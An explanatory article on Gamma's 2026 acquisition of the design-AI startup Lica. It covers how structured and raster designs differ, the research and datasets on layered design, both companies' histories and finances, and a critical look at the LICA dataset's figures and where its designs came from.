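# Gamma's acquisition of Lica and its design research lab

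## The deal in brief, and how software stores a design

In August 2026 Gamma, a company whose AI software makes presentations, documents and websites, bought Lica, a small San Francisco startup that researched AI for graphic design. Lica's co-founders, Purvanshi Mehta and Priyaa Kalyanaraman, now lead a new design research lab at Gamma. The lab plans to explore communication that mixes media, and presentation styles that suit different audiences, according to *Rethinking Team Building*, a page by the conference organiser AI Engineer about a talk by Gamma's chief executive.

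In South Park Commons' *Lica*, one of the startup's investors describes its work as benchmarks and research that test how well AI models understand and produce design. Entrepreneur UK's *Beyond Prompts* (2026) says the founders aim to build an AI graphic designer that goes far beyond "mere pixel generation". That phrase relies on the distinction between a picture of a design and the editable design itself.

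### One slide, stored in two ways

A slide might have a garden photo that fills the frame, a white headline across it that reads "Spring sale starts Monday", and a button labelled "Shop now". Exporting the slide as a PNG file turns it into a raster image, which is a grid of coloured pixels. At the common size of 1920 by 1080, the grid has about two million pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. The letters of the headline are stored only as white pixels, and nothing in the file marks where they stop and the garden starts.

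A structured design stores the same slide as a list of separately editable pieces called components. The headline is a text component with its characters, font, size, colour and position. The photo is an image component, which points to a picture file and records how to crop and place it. The button is a group of two components, a label and a rounded rectangle. The rectangle is a vector graphic, which means the file holds instructions for drawing it, usually in the SVG format. The list also sets the layer order, with the photo at the back and the headline and button in front.

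To show the slide on a screen, a rendering engine reads the list and works out the colour of every pixel, as a web browser does with every page it opens. *LICA* (Hirsch, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Lica's dataset, treats rendering as a late step. The design is a description in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values, and standard web tools can turn that description into an image whenever someone needs one. The photo inside the design is still a raster image, and should be, because forcing a photograph into vector shapes can make it harder to edit.

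If the sale moves to Friday, the program replaces one word in the structured file and the engine redraws the slide. The garden looks exactly the same because its pixels come from a photo file that the edit didn't change. The main risk is that the new text won't fit. A longer word, such as "Wednesday", might push the headline onto a second line and into the button.

In the raster file there is no word to swap. Someone, or some program, has to rebuild the headline first. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReDesign*, built a system for this job, and its handling of text shows how much work the job involves:

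1. A text-recognition tool finds the headline and reads it.
2. A segmentation model marks which pixels belong to the letters, and the system lifts them out.
3. An inpainting model fills the hole with invented garden.
4. A font-recognition model picks the nearest font, and the system fits the size and other type settings to match.

The user can type "Friday" only after these steps, several of which involve a guess. The leaves behind the letters are not in the file, so the inpainting model has to make up plausible ones. Yun and colleagues describe the difficulty as a many-to-one mapping. Many different layered files would produce the same pixels, so it is impossible to tell from the pixels alone which file they came from.

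They also measured how well such rebuilding works. They exported 909 files from Figma, a design program, as flat images and had several systems rebuild the designs from those images. The researchers then applied the same 14,796 edits to the originals and the rebuilt versions and compared the results. Systems that only split the image into layers handled deleting or rotating an element fairly well, but colour changes often spilled into the background or a neighbouring element. An AI agent that ran ReDesign's tools in one long sequence did badly on text, because early mistakes accumulated and text was usually the first thing to become unreadable. ReDesign, which checks each split before making the next, did best on every type of edit, though its own makers designed the test.

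An easier method is to give the flat slide to an image model and ask it to change the day to Friday. This often works well enough for a social media post, but the model redraws the whole picture, so it may also change the garden. The UniWorld Team's *UniWorld-Design* (2026) warns that such edits may alter content that should have stayed the same. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same instability even for operations as simple as resizing text.

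A stack of transparent pictures, or layers, is a halfway form between a flat picture and a fully structured design. The layers are called RGBA because each pixel has values for red, green, blue and alpha, which is its opacity. The button is easy to move if the layer beneath it is complete, but if a program has cut out only the visible parts, moving the button leaves a hole in the garden. *UniWorld-Design* therefore trains its model on layers that keep their hidden portions, and reports 37% less colour error per layer than an earlier model, Qwen-Image-Layered. Dense text remains difficult for the model. A headline on its own transparent layer is also still a picture, so Yun and colleagues had to run text recognition on such layers before anyone could retype a word.

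### Two ways for AI to make the slide

An image model paints the slide as pixels. In the method that *UniWorld-Design* uses, called flow matching, training blends a clean picture x with random noise n in some proportion t, giving (1 − t)x + tn, and the model learns to predict the difference n − x. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, where t is 1, and removes a share of the predicted difference at each step until t reaches 0. The prompt steers every prediction. (In practice the arithmetic runs on a compressed version of the picture.)

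Because the model works on the whole canvas at once, it is good at light, texture and a consistent mood. It can let the headline's shadow fall across the leaves, for example. The usual fault is that the result is flat, so a user who wants to change one word faces the raster problem again. A better picture does not help, because the output has no place to record components. Wu and colleagues call this the "last mile" between a generated image and one that people can use.

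A language model produces text, so it makes a slide by writing it as HTML (the code of web pages), JSON or SVG, which a rendering engine then draws. Gamma's product works partly this way. AI Engineer describes a conversion layer that turns a model's HTML into structured content for Gamma's editor, with the images, charts and diagrams filled in.

Here the headline is stored as characters in a font, and every component stays editable after the model has finished. Hirsch and colleagues point out that local edits also save computation over a long series of revisions, because the model doesn't have to regenerate the rest of the slide each time.

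AI-made designs tend to go wrong in how they look. A language model may place the headline 120 pixels from the left at a size of 72 without having the drawn slide as input, unless the software renders a draft and feeds the picture back. Text then overruns its box or lands on something of the same colour. Y Combinator's *Design Arena*, the pitch of a startup that ranks AI-made designs, says that models which pass bar exams still produce interfaces with "white text on a white background", though the startup has an obvious interest in saying so. Lica's own tests of leading models in April 2026 provide more systematic evidence. In *Graphic-Design-Bench*, Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) found that the models could identify what a design was for but remained weak at spatial reasoning over complex layouts and at writing accurate vector code. These results may not hold for later models.

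A product can combine the two approaches. A language model can write the layout with an empty image component for the garden, which an image model then fills. Gamma has both parts: the same AI Engineer page mentions an image pipeline that connects to several models through shared interfaces. The word "Monday" then stays text. The only problem arises if the image model paints lettering into the photo, where it is as hard to edit as in any other raster image.

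### Why examples and tests are scarce

Both kinds of model learn from training data, a large collection of examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the examples. For an image model, each example is a picture with a caption, and the web has billions of these. A model that writes or recovers structured designs needs layered source files, which are mostly not on the web. Wu and colleagues explain that designers work in layers in Photoshop or PowerPoint but usually export a single flat image, so the clean layers remain in proprietary design files.

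The public collections were correspondingly small. Crello, a set of layered designs from 2021 that researchers still use, has about 23,000. PrismLayersPro has 20,000, with layouts from real designs and pictures from image models. CGL-Dataset, with 60,548 advertising posters, and PKU-PosterLayout, with 9,974, record much less about each design, giving only labelled rectangles around elements such as logos and text. A rectangle shows where a headline is but not its font, its colour or what lies underneath. Hirsch and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because AI tools need structured examples before they can give users control over a design, and existing datasets rarely contain that structure.

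Some teams collected source files. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) describes gathering many Photoshop documents because earlier work had relied on synthetic data or on simple designs such as Crello's. Some files had hundreds of layers, so the team merged layers that did not overlap. *OmniPSD* (2025) reports collecting more than 200,000 real Photoshop files from online design repositories. This is a big improvement on Crello, but it is less useful for work on headlines because the team removed all the text layers for the task of generating a design from a prompt. The team thought software should add text at the end.

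Wu and colleagues tried generating the data instead. Their program starts from an existing design, keeps the background and some of the foreground, and adds pieces from other designs, photographs and newly rendered text, placed to overlap as little as possible. They then trained the same layer-splitting model twice, once on 18,000 of these composites and once on 18,000 PrismLayersPro designs. The model trained on composites scored better on most measures. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as a rebuilt layer gets closer to the true one, was 27.23 decibels rather than 26.22, or roughly a fifth less squared error. The team tested up to 500,000 composites, but the most realistic-looking layers came from training on 20,000 and the most realistic whole images from 30,000.

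The UniWorld Team distrusts this approach. It argues that layers built from generated assets inherit the generator's biases and that any content hidden behind another element is invented, so the team trained on designers' own Photoshop files. Wu and colleagues offer a partial answer. They explicitly assume that the elements of a graphic design are modular enough for a model to learn to separate them without learning exactly how they depend on each other. That seems right for the button on the garden slide, but less so for the headline, which a designer made white because of the dark leaves behind it. A model that only takes slides apart may not need to learn such dependencies, but a model that composes slides does, and shuffled parts are poor training data for that.

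More layered design data has become available since then, but researchers still use the old collections. *Editing Images into Reusable Layers via Compositional Edit-Prior Distillation* (October 2026) takes the native layered designs in its training set from Crello and PrismLayersPro. *FolioWeaver* (November 2026) lists several newer sources of layered data, including Lica's dataset.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, which lets people compare models on equal terms. Design also had few benchmarks. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) found no public benchmark that rigorously checked the claims of tools that build apps and websites from a written request. For *UI-Bench*, they ran ten tools on 30 prompts and had experts compare the resulting 300 sites in pairs, which produced more than 4,000 judgments. This is a sound way to find out which tool experts prefer, but it is slow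 to repeat for every new model, and a preference between two sites does not by itself show what is wrong with the worse one.

A program can do part of the checking, such as whether the headline's font size is correct or the button is in front of the photo, but only if it has a source file that records those facts. So the shortage of layered files held back testing as well as training. Deganutti and colleagues note that some tasks in their own benchmark, such as completing a layout with a piece missing, can't be created from flat images.

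Other parts of design have no correct answer to score against. Hirsch and colleagues note that a layout can score perfectly on alignment and overlap and still fail because the least important line is the biggest, while a poster that overlaps its elements on purpose loses marks for it. An AI model can act as the judge, but its scores shift with the wording of its instructions and are hard to reproduce. To illustrate the underlying difficulty, they describe a bold, lopsided layout that may suit a music festival but not a company report.

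## Gamma and Lica before 2026

Grant Lee, Jon Noronha and James Fox started Gamma in 2020. They knew each other from Optimizely, which sells software for running experiments on websites, according to *Investing in Gamma* (Wang, Zhang and Moore, 2025). They ran into the difficulty of layout years before any AI model could help them with it, and they first dealt with it by taking most layout decisions away from the user.

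In mid-2023, Noronha gave Asplund a long account of Gamma's early years in *Jon Noronha, co-founder of Gamma, on building AI-powered slides*. At first the three founders thought mostly about the audience. During the lockdowns people spent hours on video calls watching colleagues click through bullet points, and the founders wanted a format that would work both in a live meeting and for someone reading alone beforehand. They took inspiration from Notion, a note-taking program that in Noronha's view had reinvented the Word document by doing less.

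### Cards instead of slides

A slide has fixed proportions, usually 16 by 9, and its author has to fill it without overflowing it. Noronha blames this constraint for much bad design, such as stock photos added only to fill empty space.

Gamma uses cards instead of slides. The user mostly types, and the software arranges the card's contents in a vertical stack. Users can't drag a text box to a chosen spot, because Gamma never built that feature. On the garden slide, a longer weekday name could push the headline into the button, but in a stack the button would move down to make room.

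Noronha's main reason for this choice was that freely placed layouts break easily. A good designer's deck tends to stop looking good once the marketing team edits it. The founders also wanted presentations to work on phones, where the software has to rearrange everything for a narrow screen. It can't easily do that if the user has fixed every position by hand. The obvious drawback is that users have less control. A designer who wants a headline to overlap a corner of a photo will struggle to do it. Noronha was content for some users to do 80% of the work in Gamma and finish in PowerPoint.

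The venture capital firm Accel led Gamma's first large funding round, a seed round, in October 2021. In *The Canvas for Modern Work*, Saper (2021) explained Accel's interest without mentioning AI. She liked that a card could hold a live spreadsheet, a video or a design mockup, so that a presentation stayed current when someone changed the original. Accel didn't give the size of the round, but *Grant Lee’s Gamma Hit $2.1B by Pivoting to AI* puts it at $7 million. At the time, Gamma had no revenue and only a handful of test users, as Saper later recalled in *Investing in Gamma (again!)*.

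The founders tried GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but found it "a party trick". Noronha experimented with using it to shorten long documents for readers, in keeping with the original interest in the audience, but it didn't occur to the team that AI might write the documents. In a press release, Gamma (2025) describes its beginnings as an AI-powered replacement for PowerPoint, but Noronha and Saper both say AI entered the product later.

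Gamma opened to the public in August 2022 with the slogan "Write like a doc, present like a deck". It was the top product of the day on Product Hunt, a website where startups show new products, and about 10,000 people signed up. Then growth slowed to a steady trickle. Noronha drew two lessons from that year:

- The audience was the wrong customer. A reader may hate slides, but the author decides what to make them with, so Gamma had to please authors.
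- Most new users never got far enough to like the product. They watched a short tour and then faced an empty deck. Only those who arrived with a clear outline tended to get anywhere.

### The turn to AI in 2023

Noronha says the empty deck led him to turn to AI. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text, came out in the same month as Gamma's launch, and he saw that design work was about to change. He also retried prompts he had given GPT-3 a year earlier and got much better answers, because OpenAI had been improving the model without much publicity. The team was already building prototypes when ChatGPT appeared that November.

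Gamma also had a financial reason to turn to AI. According to Gamma (2025), by late 2022 the company had about 60,000 users, a dozen staff and enough cash for a little over a year. It spent three months rebuilding its infrastructure and interface around AI. Noronha describes an experiment with a known weak point in the product, while the company describes an effort to survive. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since a presentation tool that most newcomers abandon in the first few minutes is likely to run out of money.

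Gamma relaunched in March 2023. Users could now type a topic, or accept a suggested one, and the software would write the presentation. Noronha said in an interview that sign-ups rose within days from hundreds a day to about 10,000, and that one day had since brought 50,000. *Grant Lee* (Lee, Moore and Wang, 2025) gives similar figures, with 60,000 sign-ups in the eight months before the relaunch, or about 250 a day, and 50,000 a day afterwards.

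The technology behind this was simple. At launch Gamma sent every request to OpenAI's ChatGPT model over the internet and had no model of its own. Within a few months the chat feature worked in stages:

1. A first prompt sorts the user's message by type, such as a request to rewrite a paragraph or to find a picture.
2. The software passes the message to a prompt written for that type, which includes a few worked examples.
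3. Where the job needs pictures as well as words, the software chains text prompts and image prompts together.

The card format probably made this easier. Language models are poor at judging where things will go on a page, as Deganutti and colleagues found again in 2026, but a Gamma card doesn't require positions. The model can supply the words and the kind of arrangement, and the software determines the rest. Noronha compares content and design to a Rubik's Cube, where fixing one side disturbs another. His favourite example is a request to turn a paragraph into a timeline, which changes the text as well as the shapes on the card, because a paragraph cut into pieces doesn't read like a timeline.

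After the relaunch, many new users assumed that only the AI could change a presentation, and they filled Gamma's support inbox with questions about how to edit the text. They could click on it and type, as everything on a Gamma card had been editable from the start. The users who asked clearly wanted to edit by hand, but many had come for the AI and hadn't noticed that they could. Noronha thinks other AI products of that spring had taught people to expect results they couldn't edit.

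By mid-2023 people were making millions of presentations a month with Gamma, and the company had revenue to lose if a change went wrong. Noronha had become afraid to alter a prompt, which felt to him like editing a million lines of code without tests. Gamma had built an internal tool that ran a changed prompt on many saved examples so that staff could compare the results. Such a tool helps catch changes that break something, but it helps less in deciding whether the new slides look better, which is the harder problem that Hirsch and colleagues later described.

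Accel led Gamma's second large round, the Series A, in May 2024. Gamma's announcement, linked from *Our Series A in Gamma* (Natarajan, 2024), gives the amount as $12 million. Together with the seed round, that makes $19 million, but Gamma says it had raised $23 million before November 2025. The other $4 million may be a smaller, unannounced investment.

In 2025 Gamma began selling to larger customers. It released AI image editing, a design assistant called Gamma Agent, team plans, and an API that lets other software create Gamma documents automatically. Saper mentions customers who use the API to turn meeting notes into presentations or completed web forms into sales proposals. Nobody watches these documents being created, so a badly broken layout can go straight to a client.

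### What the figures of November 2025 mean

On 10 November 2025 Gamma announced its third funding round, a Series B of $68 million at a valuation of $2.1 billion. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Accel and several smaller firms joined. Cooley's *Gamma Secures $68 Million Series B* (2025) gives the same terms, but Cooley is Gamma's law firm and not an independent source. Some of the money went to early employees for their shares rather than to the company, but Gamma did not say how much.

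Gamma published these figures about itself on the same day:

| Measure | Gamma's figure |
|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | just over $100 million |
| Profit | profitable for two years, amount not given |
| Users | 70 million |
| Presentations, websites and documents made so far | more than 400 million |
| New ones each day | more than 1 million |
| Employees | 50 |

ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company has at one moment. Someone who subscribed yesterday at $10 a month adds $120 to it, even if they cancel next week. For a company growing this fast, ARR is well above what customers have actually paid over the past year. The research firm Sacra estimates that Gamma's ARR rose from $30.5 million at the end of 2024 to $102 million in October 2025. If it rose in a straight line, subscribers paid about $55 million over those ten months. (Sacra's profile needs some caution,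 since it also gives 2016 as the year of Gamma's founding.)

Gamma's $100 million of ARR comes to $2 million for each of its 50 employees. Gamma says a company like it would typically have 200 people, which would make the figure $500,000. The ratio shows that Gamma's payroll is small relative to its sales, which makes its claim of profitability more plausible. But it doesn't measure profit or how hard anyone works, because a company can pay outsiders for things that would otherwise need staff. Gamma started out on rented AI models, whose cost tends to grow with use rather than headcount. It also worked with more than 1,000 small-scale influencers, who aren't counted among the 50 employees.

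Lee and colleagues add that Gamma reached this size without spending anything on advertising. That seems doubtful, because the link to Gamma's website in Natarajan's 2024 post still has the tracking labels of a paid Google search advertisement.

The same $100 million comes to $1.43 per user a year. That figure is low mostly because of who is counted as a user. Wang and colleagues, who invested for Andreessen Horowitz, say that 70 million people have adopted Gamma "since launch". That would seem to include a teacher who made one set of slides in 2023 and never came back. Far fewer people are active on any one day. Users make roughly a million new pieces a day, so no more than about a million people, or 1.4% of the total, can be creating one.

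The number of paying customers is more useful. Sacra puts it at over 600,000, or a little under 1% of users. Each then pays about $167 a year on average, or $14 a month, which falls between Gamma's $8 and $18 plans and so looks plausible. The $1.43 does at least show how much the business depends on a small minority who pay, and how many free users it has to serve at its own expense. (The day after Gamma announced 70 million users, Lee and colleagues wrote of 100 million. They did not explain the difference, and the larger number would bring the ratio down to $1.)

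The $2.1 billion valuation is 21 times ARR and 69 times Sacra's ARR figure for the end of 2024, so the investors were paying for growth. If ARR doubled again, the multiple would fall to 10.5. But at that valuation, $68 million buys only about 3% of the company. The valuation applies the price a few investors agreed to pay for that small stake to the whole company, and a buyer of all of Gamma might offer more or much less. It is also weak evidence of the product's quality, except that the investors expected many more people to pay for it.

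### Lica's first idea: documents as videos

Lica started in 2023 from nearly the same complaint as Gamma, which was already adding thousands of users a day. Priyaa Kalyanaraman, a product manager, had led the graphic design app Microsoft Designer and worked on bringing generative AI into Microsoft's office programs. According to Shoptalk's *2025 Speakers* (2025), she then built augmented-reality products at Snap and worked on self-driving cars at Waymo.

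In early 2023 she entered an AI hackathon run by the investment firm Craft Ventures. She couldn't find teammates, so she wrote specifications, split the app into small pieces and had an AI tool from the software company Replit write the code. In 48 hours she built DocuTok, an app for making dull documents fun, which won the $10,000 grand prize. This account comes from Replit, which used it to advertise its product. StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Lica World raising $4M in December 2024* also lists Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, among Lica's investors.

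Kalyanaraman was not sure DocuTok was a business. She kept building small apps and showing them to users until a mutual friend introduced her to Purvanshi Mehta, who became Lica's chief technology officer. Mehta had researched multimodal learning since 2018, working on models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and pictures. She writes in Sessionize's *Purvanshi Mehta* that she had also been on Microsoft's early Copilot teams, which put language models into the Office programs.

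The two had both noticed that people differ in how they like to take in information but have to accept whatever format the author picked. Some people, for example, would rather watch a two-minute video than read a report. Lica was supposed to let the author concentrate on the story while software produced the video, audio or text.

This is close to the idea Gamma had given up the year before, when Noronha concluded that a product for readers has to win over authors first. Lica seems to have reached the same conclusion quickly, since Replit's profile already describes Lica as a tool for people who make videos, and every later version of the product is also for authors.

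### Screen recordings, then brands

Purvanshi Mehta gave her fullest explanation of why Lica began with video in October 2024, in Coruzant Technologies' *Purvanshi Mehta Podcast Transcript*. She said the company was trying to build "AGI for design" and was starting with a video assistant because video holds attention best and most people who need videos at work can't make them. She put that group at 90% of business creators but gave no source.

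She also criticised the video generators of the time for replacing filmed footage with invented footage, which businesses rarely want. A business wants to show its own product, with its own logo and colours, and explain something about it, so Lica would work mainly with material the customer already had.

Lica's first product, launched on 13 January 2025, turned a raw screen recording of someone using software into a finished demonstration with cuts, zooms and an AI voice-over. Users could ask for changes in a chat or make them by hand. Product Hunt's *Lica* describes it as a tool for product teams. Accel's *Lica World* adds sales and customer support staff, and says the product can save someone a meeting or a long document, so it still had something in common with DocuTok.

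By then Lica had raised a $4 million seed round, again led by Accel, in December 2024. StartupIntros lists this as its only round, but Replit mentions an earlier, smaller one from when the product still had a waiting list.

Lica changed its target customers within about ten weeks. In late March 2025, Kalyanaraman pitched it at Shoptalk, a retail trade conference, as video software for brands and their marketing teams. The founders haven't publicly explained why they moved on from product demos. Weak demand is one possibility. The product had only 27 followers on Product Hunt, although follower counts there are a poor guide to sales. The change was also smaller than it looks, because months before the demo tool launched, Mehta was already describing a mid-sized company that asks for seven Instagram videos in its own style for the coming week.

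Her comments about such companies help explain the next step, from video to graphic design in general. She said designers lose much of their time to resizing because LinkedIn, Twitter and Instagram require different shapes. She wanted people to do the creative work once and let software produce the other versions.

That is hard to do with finished pixels. If software shrinks a wide 1920 by 1080 video to fit a tall 1080 by 1920 frame, the video fills less than a third of the frame. If it crops the video to fill the frame, more than two thirds of the width is lost, probably including part of the headline. A designer would instead enlarge the headline, move it above the product and put the logo somewhere else. Software can do the same only if it has the headline, product and logo as separate components.

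A program can also check a design against brand rules and correct it far more easily if the design is structured than if it is a flat picture. A shop may, for example, insist on one typeface, two colours and a clear margin around its logo.

Lica built its own rendering engine. For video, such an engine has to work out a new picture for every frame. If a button slides in from the left, moving from position −300 to position 120 in one second, the file needs only the two positions and the two times. Halfway through, at a steady speed, the engine draws the button at −300 + 0.5 × 420 = −90. At 30 frames a second, it repeats this calculation 30 times each second for every moving component. An engine like this is useful to a company that makes videos for shops. It is also useful for research, because it can draw any number of structured designs as images for a model to learn from.

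During 2025 Mehta started to describe the company differently. In her Sessionize profile, she says Lica builds "foundational" models for graphic design, meaning large general models that can serve many tasks, and offers to explain why design is a blind spot for most AI models. Lica's customers were still online shops. Entrepreneur UK describes a Los Angeles fashion brand that used Lica to turn plain product photos into lifestyle pictures and video advertisements, and went from idea to running advertisement in 24 hours. The brand's sales reportedly improved too, but the article gives no figures. The example is one of Lica's own case studies and the article reads much like an advertisement, so it is better evidence of what Lica was selling than of how well the product worked.

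Entrepreneur UK also attributes the turn to editable designs to users being stuck in "prompting loops", in which they kept asking an image model for new versions and each one had a different fault. In March 2026, Lica offered a tool to address this. Smith (2026), in *Users Can Now Turn AI Images Into Editable Designs With GPT-4o*, describes how it took a picture from OpenAI's GPT-4o and made its text, fonts, colours and positions editable. This is the reverse of rendering, and it involves the guesswork that Yun and colleagues measured when they rebuilt designs from flat images. Smith gives no test results for the tool.

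Lica's customers then changed again. South Park Commons, which invested in both companies, now describes Lica's work as a service to research labs building the next design models, and doesn't mention shops or marketing teams.

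## The LICA dataset, March 2026

In March 2026 Hirsch and colleagues, who all worked at Lica, published a paper about LICA (Layered Image Composition Annotations), a collection of 1,550,244 layered designs. It is roughly 67 times the size of Crello. A lab with access to the files could use them to train a model that writes editable slides, but Lica has released only about 1,100 of the designs.

The basic unit is the layout, which is one finished page, slide or post. Layouts that share a design concept make up a template, so a presentation template might have twelve slides with the same fonts and colours. Each layout comes with a structured file, a rendered picture and some plain English text. The text consists of a description, an analysis of how the design looks, and a "user intent", which is a request that the design would answer.

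### The garden slide as a LICA record

The garden slide from the opening section would look roughly like this in LICA, with simplified labels. "Monday" is now yellow, and the headline now rises into place just after the slide opens.

```
canvas: 1920 x 1080
components, from back to front:

1. type: image         description: "a garden in spring"
   frame:  left 0, top 0, width 1920, height 1080
   asset:  garden.jpg, width 2400, height 1600
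   offset: -240 across, -260 down

2. type: text          content: "Spring sale starts Monday"
   left 120, top 300, width 960, height 90
   font Lato, size 72, weight 700, colour #FFFFFF
   line height 120%, letter spacing 0, align left
   style range: characters 19 to 24, colour #FFD400
   animation: rise, 0.56 s    start: 0.5 s    duration: 5 s

3. type: group         left 120, top 460, width 300, height 90
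   3a. type: vector    rounded-box.svg
   3b. type: text      content: "Shop now", size 36
```

LICA has four types of component: text, image, vector graphic and group. Each component has a width, a height and a position in pixels from the left and top of the canvas. It can also have an opacity, a setting that hides it, and a transform that rotates, stretches or flips it.

Text components have the most fields. Besides those above, they can have a curvature, which bends the line of letters into an arc, and a flag for whether the box grows to fit the text. Hirsch and colleagues count more than 2,700 font families, 240,000 rotated text boxes and 105,000 curved ones.

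A style range changes the look of part of a text. The one in the example makes "Monday" yellow by specifying characters 19 to 24, counting from zero. If the sale moves to Friday, the range still fits because "Friday" also has six letters. With "Wednesday", the renderer would make "Wednes" yellow and leave "day" white, so a program that edits the words has to update the range too.

Positions in the format are fixed, unlike on a Gamma card, so the button doesn't move down if the headline runs onto a second line. A program could still detect the overlap from the numbers in the file, because a two-line headline would end about 473 pixels from the top and the button starts at 460.

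For photos, LICA separates the frame from the asset. The frame is the window viewers see on the slide, and the asset is the whole picture behind it. In the example, the photo is 2400 pixels wide and the frame is 1920, so 480 columns of pixels are always hidden. The offset of −240 centres the photo by hiding 240 columns on each side.

If someone changes that number from −240 to −400, the renderer draws the photo 160 pixels further left behind the frame. The slide loses 160 pixel columns of garden on its left edge and gains 160 on its right, while the headline and button don't move. The change is easy to reverse because the asset still has the whole photo. A file with only the cropped picture would have no pixels to fill the gap on the right. An optional clip path can also cut the photo to a circle or another non-rectangular shape.

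A group lets a program move several components at once. For example, changing the left value of the button's group moves the label and the box together. Groups can contain other groups. A frame grid is a special kind of group that arranges several photos in rows and columns for a collage.

Animation needs three fields: the motion, the moment it starts and how long the component stays on screen. In the example, the renderer hides the headline for half a second, then moves it upwards for 0.56 seconds, or about 17 frames at 30 frames a second. The headline then stays still until 5.5 seconds. LICA has 32 types of motion and 11 transitions between slides. A later Lica paper, *Evaluating Design Video Generation* (Deganutti, Cao and colleagues, 2026), sorts the motion names into ten classes because many of the motions, such as "rise" and "ascend", differ only in timing.

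### What the collection contains

Two of LICA's 20 categories account for two thirds of its layouts. Instagram posts make up 38.7% and presentations 28.9%, followed by educational material with 8.1% and flyers with 4.8%. The smallest category, art and design, has 2,649 layouts. About a third of the layouts are square and another third are widescreen, like the garden slide.

The paper's table of components lists 8.1 million texts, 7.0 million images, 5.3 million groups and 4.2 million vector graphics. The total is 24.7 million, or about 16 per layout. The average is 12.5 without the groups, which only hold other components together.

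Most of the 971,850 templates have a single layout. The other 107,728 have between 2 and 24, averaging a little over six. These multi-layout templates are probably the most useful part of the dataset for a company that makes presentations, because a model can learn from them what a designer keeps the same from slide to slide and what changes.

Only 27,261 layouts, or 1.8%, are animated. Most of these are social media videos, and 6,576 are presentations. Hirsch and colleagues say no earlier design dataset recorded motion.

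LICA contains almost no charts. The paper reports 300 data visualisation elements in the whole collection, which includes 448,623 presentation slides. Designers may have drawn other charts with ordinary lines and boxes, but a bar drawn as a box doesn't record the value it represents. LICA therefore seems a poor source for learning how to present data such as sales figures, though a good one for learning how to arrange titles and photos.

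The paper's totals are inconsistent. Its introduction gives more than 20.6 million components, about 4 million fewer than the table. Excluding vector graphics brings the table's total to 20.5 million, which is close but doesn't match. The paper also gives 1,548,444 layouts in one place, 971,670 templates in another, and a table of animated layouts that adds up to 27,257. These smaller differences look like the result of counting on different days. The larger figures are probably more reliable, since the 20 category counts add up to exactly 1,550,244 and the four component counts to exactly 24,678,024.

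### How Lica made and checked the designs

According to Hirsch and colleagues, Lica first chose the categories and had a large language model write many design requests for each. Hired outside annotators then used Lica's rendering engine, with an editing screen on top, to build new designs for the dataset that fit the requests in a variety of styles.

Programs checked that every file was complete and valid. A quality team then checked the rendered layout and its components for wrong types, incorrect layer order and missing font details. Layouts that failed went back to the annotators. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators, their design experience or the share of layouts that failed. At one minute per layout, the manual review would take about 25,800 hours, or a year's work for 13 people.

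At least one published record has errors. In the video paper, Deganutti and colleagues print the details of a 37-second vertical fashion clip. The headline, "GATHERING", bounces in at the start, and three photos of models follow at 13.1, 24.4 and 34.4 seconds. But the headline and background vanish before four seconds, so viewers would see an empty canvas for nine seconds before the first photo.

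The start times make much more sense as frame counts, at 30 frames a second. The photos then appear at 0.44, 0.81 and 1.15 seconds and stay on screen for 3.45, 3.07 and 2.74 seconds, so all three disappear at about 3.89 seconds, when the headline does. Someone seems to have mixed up the units, either in the dataset or in the program that read it. One clip can't show how common the problem is, but a model trained on such timings would learn to leave long blanks.

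The descriptions in the same record are also weak. Six of the image components are described as black or transparent. Four of these are 4 pixels high and 211 wide, so they are presumably decorative lines. Wording such as "The image provided is entirely black" suggests an AI model wrote the descriptions from files that hadn't displayed properly.

### Two accounts of where the designs came from

A few weeks after the LICA paper, Lica published GraphicDesignBench (GDB), a benchmark that takes its test material from LICA. In the GDB paper, Deganutti and colleagues describe the dataset as design templates "sourced from a commercial design platform". They don't name the platform or mention hired annotators in that sentence. Elad Hirsch and Purvanshi Mehta co-wrote both papers.

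Lica's later publications don't settle whether the layouts were new designs by annotators or templates from a platform. Lica's *GDB* (2026), the page for the benchmark's data, refers to "real design layouts", and Lica's *GDBench-Video* (2026) uses nearly the same words for the animated ones. *Evaluating Design Video Generation* describes the motions as set "at authoring time". These descriptions would fit either origin.

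The "commercial design platform" may have been Lica's own software, although "sourced from" would be an odd way to describe that. Or the annotators may have rebuilt existing templates in Lica's format, which would make both papers partly right. Several details in the LICA paper fit the second explanation. The editing screen let annotators import design assets and inspect their layers. The quality team checked that the component structure "accurately reconstructs the rendered design", which makes most sense if there was an earlier design to reconstruct. The user intents also read more like descriptions of finished slides than requests written in advance; one includes "two adorable abstract figures leaning in for a kiss".

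The time and money required also suggest that annotators did not design every layout from scratch. If each new design took ten minutes, 1.55 million of them would take about 129 working years. Lica's entire $4 million seed round works out to $2.58 per layout. However, annotators could have made simple variations much faster, and Lica has not publicly confirmed that they copied or converted anything.

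The origin of the designs matters first because it affects what rights Lica has. If annotators made new designs under contract, Lica could normally have secured the rights to their work. If the templates came from a platform, the rights would depend on the platform's terms or on an agreement with it, and some licences let customers use a template but not republish it or train a model on it. The page for the benchmark data offers the files under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but Lica can only license what it has the right to license. The rights to photos and fonts are a separate question under either account. For instance, the photos of the three models in the fashion clip may belong to whoever took them.

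The source of the designs also affects their quality. Templates on a commercial platform have passed some test of usefulness, because people choose them over competing ones. New designs would depend on the skill of the annotators, whom the paper barely describes, and on requests written by a language model, which may cover only a narrow range of what people ask for.

New designs would be better for testing AI models, though. Pictures of a platform's templates are often on the open web, so they may be in a model's training data. The model could then recognise a design in a test instead of analysing it.

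### Other collections, and what researchers can download

Hirsch and colleagues call LICA an order of magnitude larger than earlier work. This is true of the four datasets they compare it with, Crello and three others that record little more than labelled rectangles. LICA is only about eight times as large as OmniPSD, a set of 200,000 Photoshop files that they leave out of the comparison. *FolioWeaver* also lists MLCID, a dataset of about 2 million samples, though each has only two to four layers.

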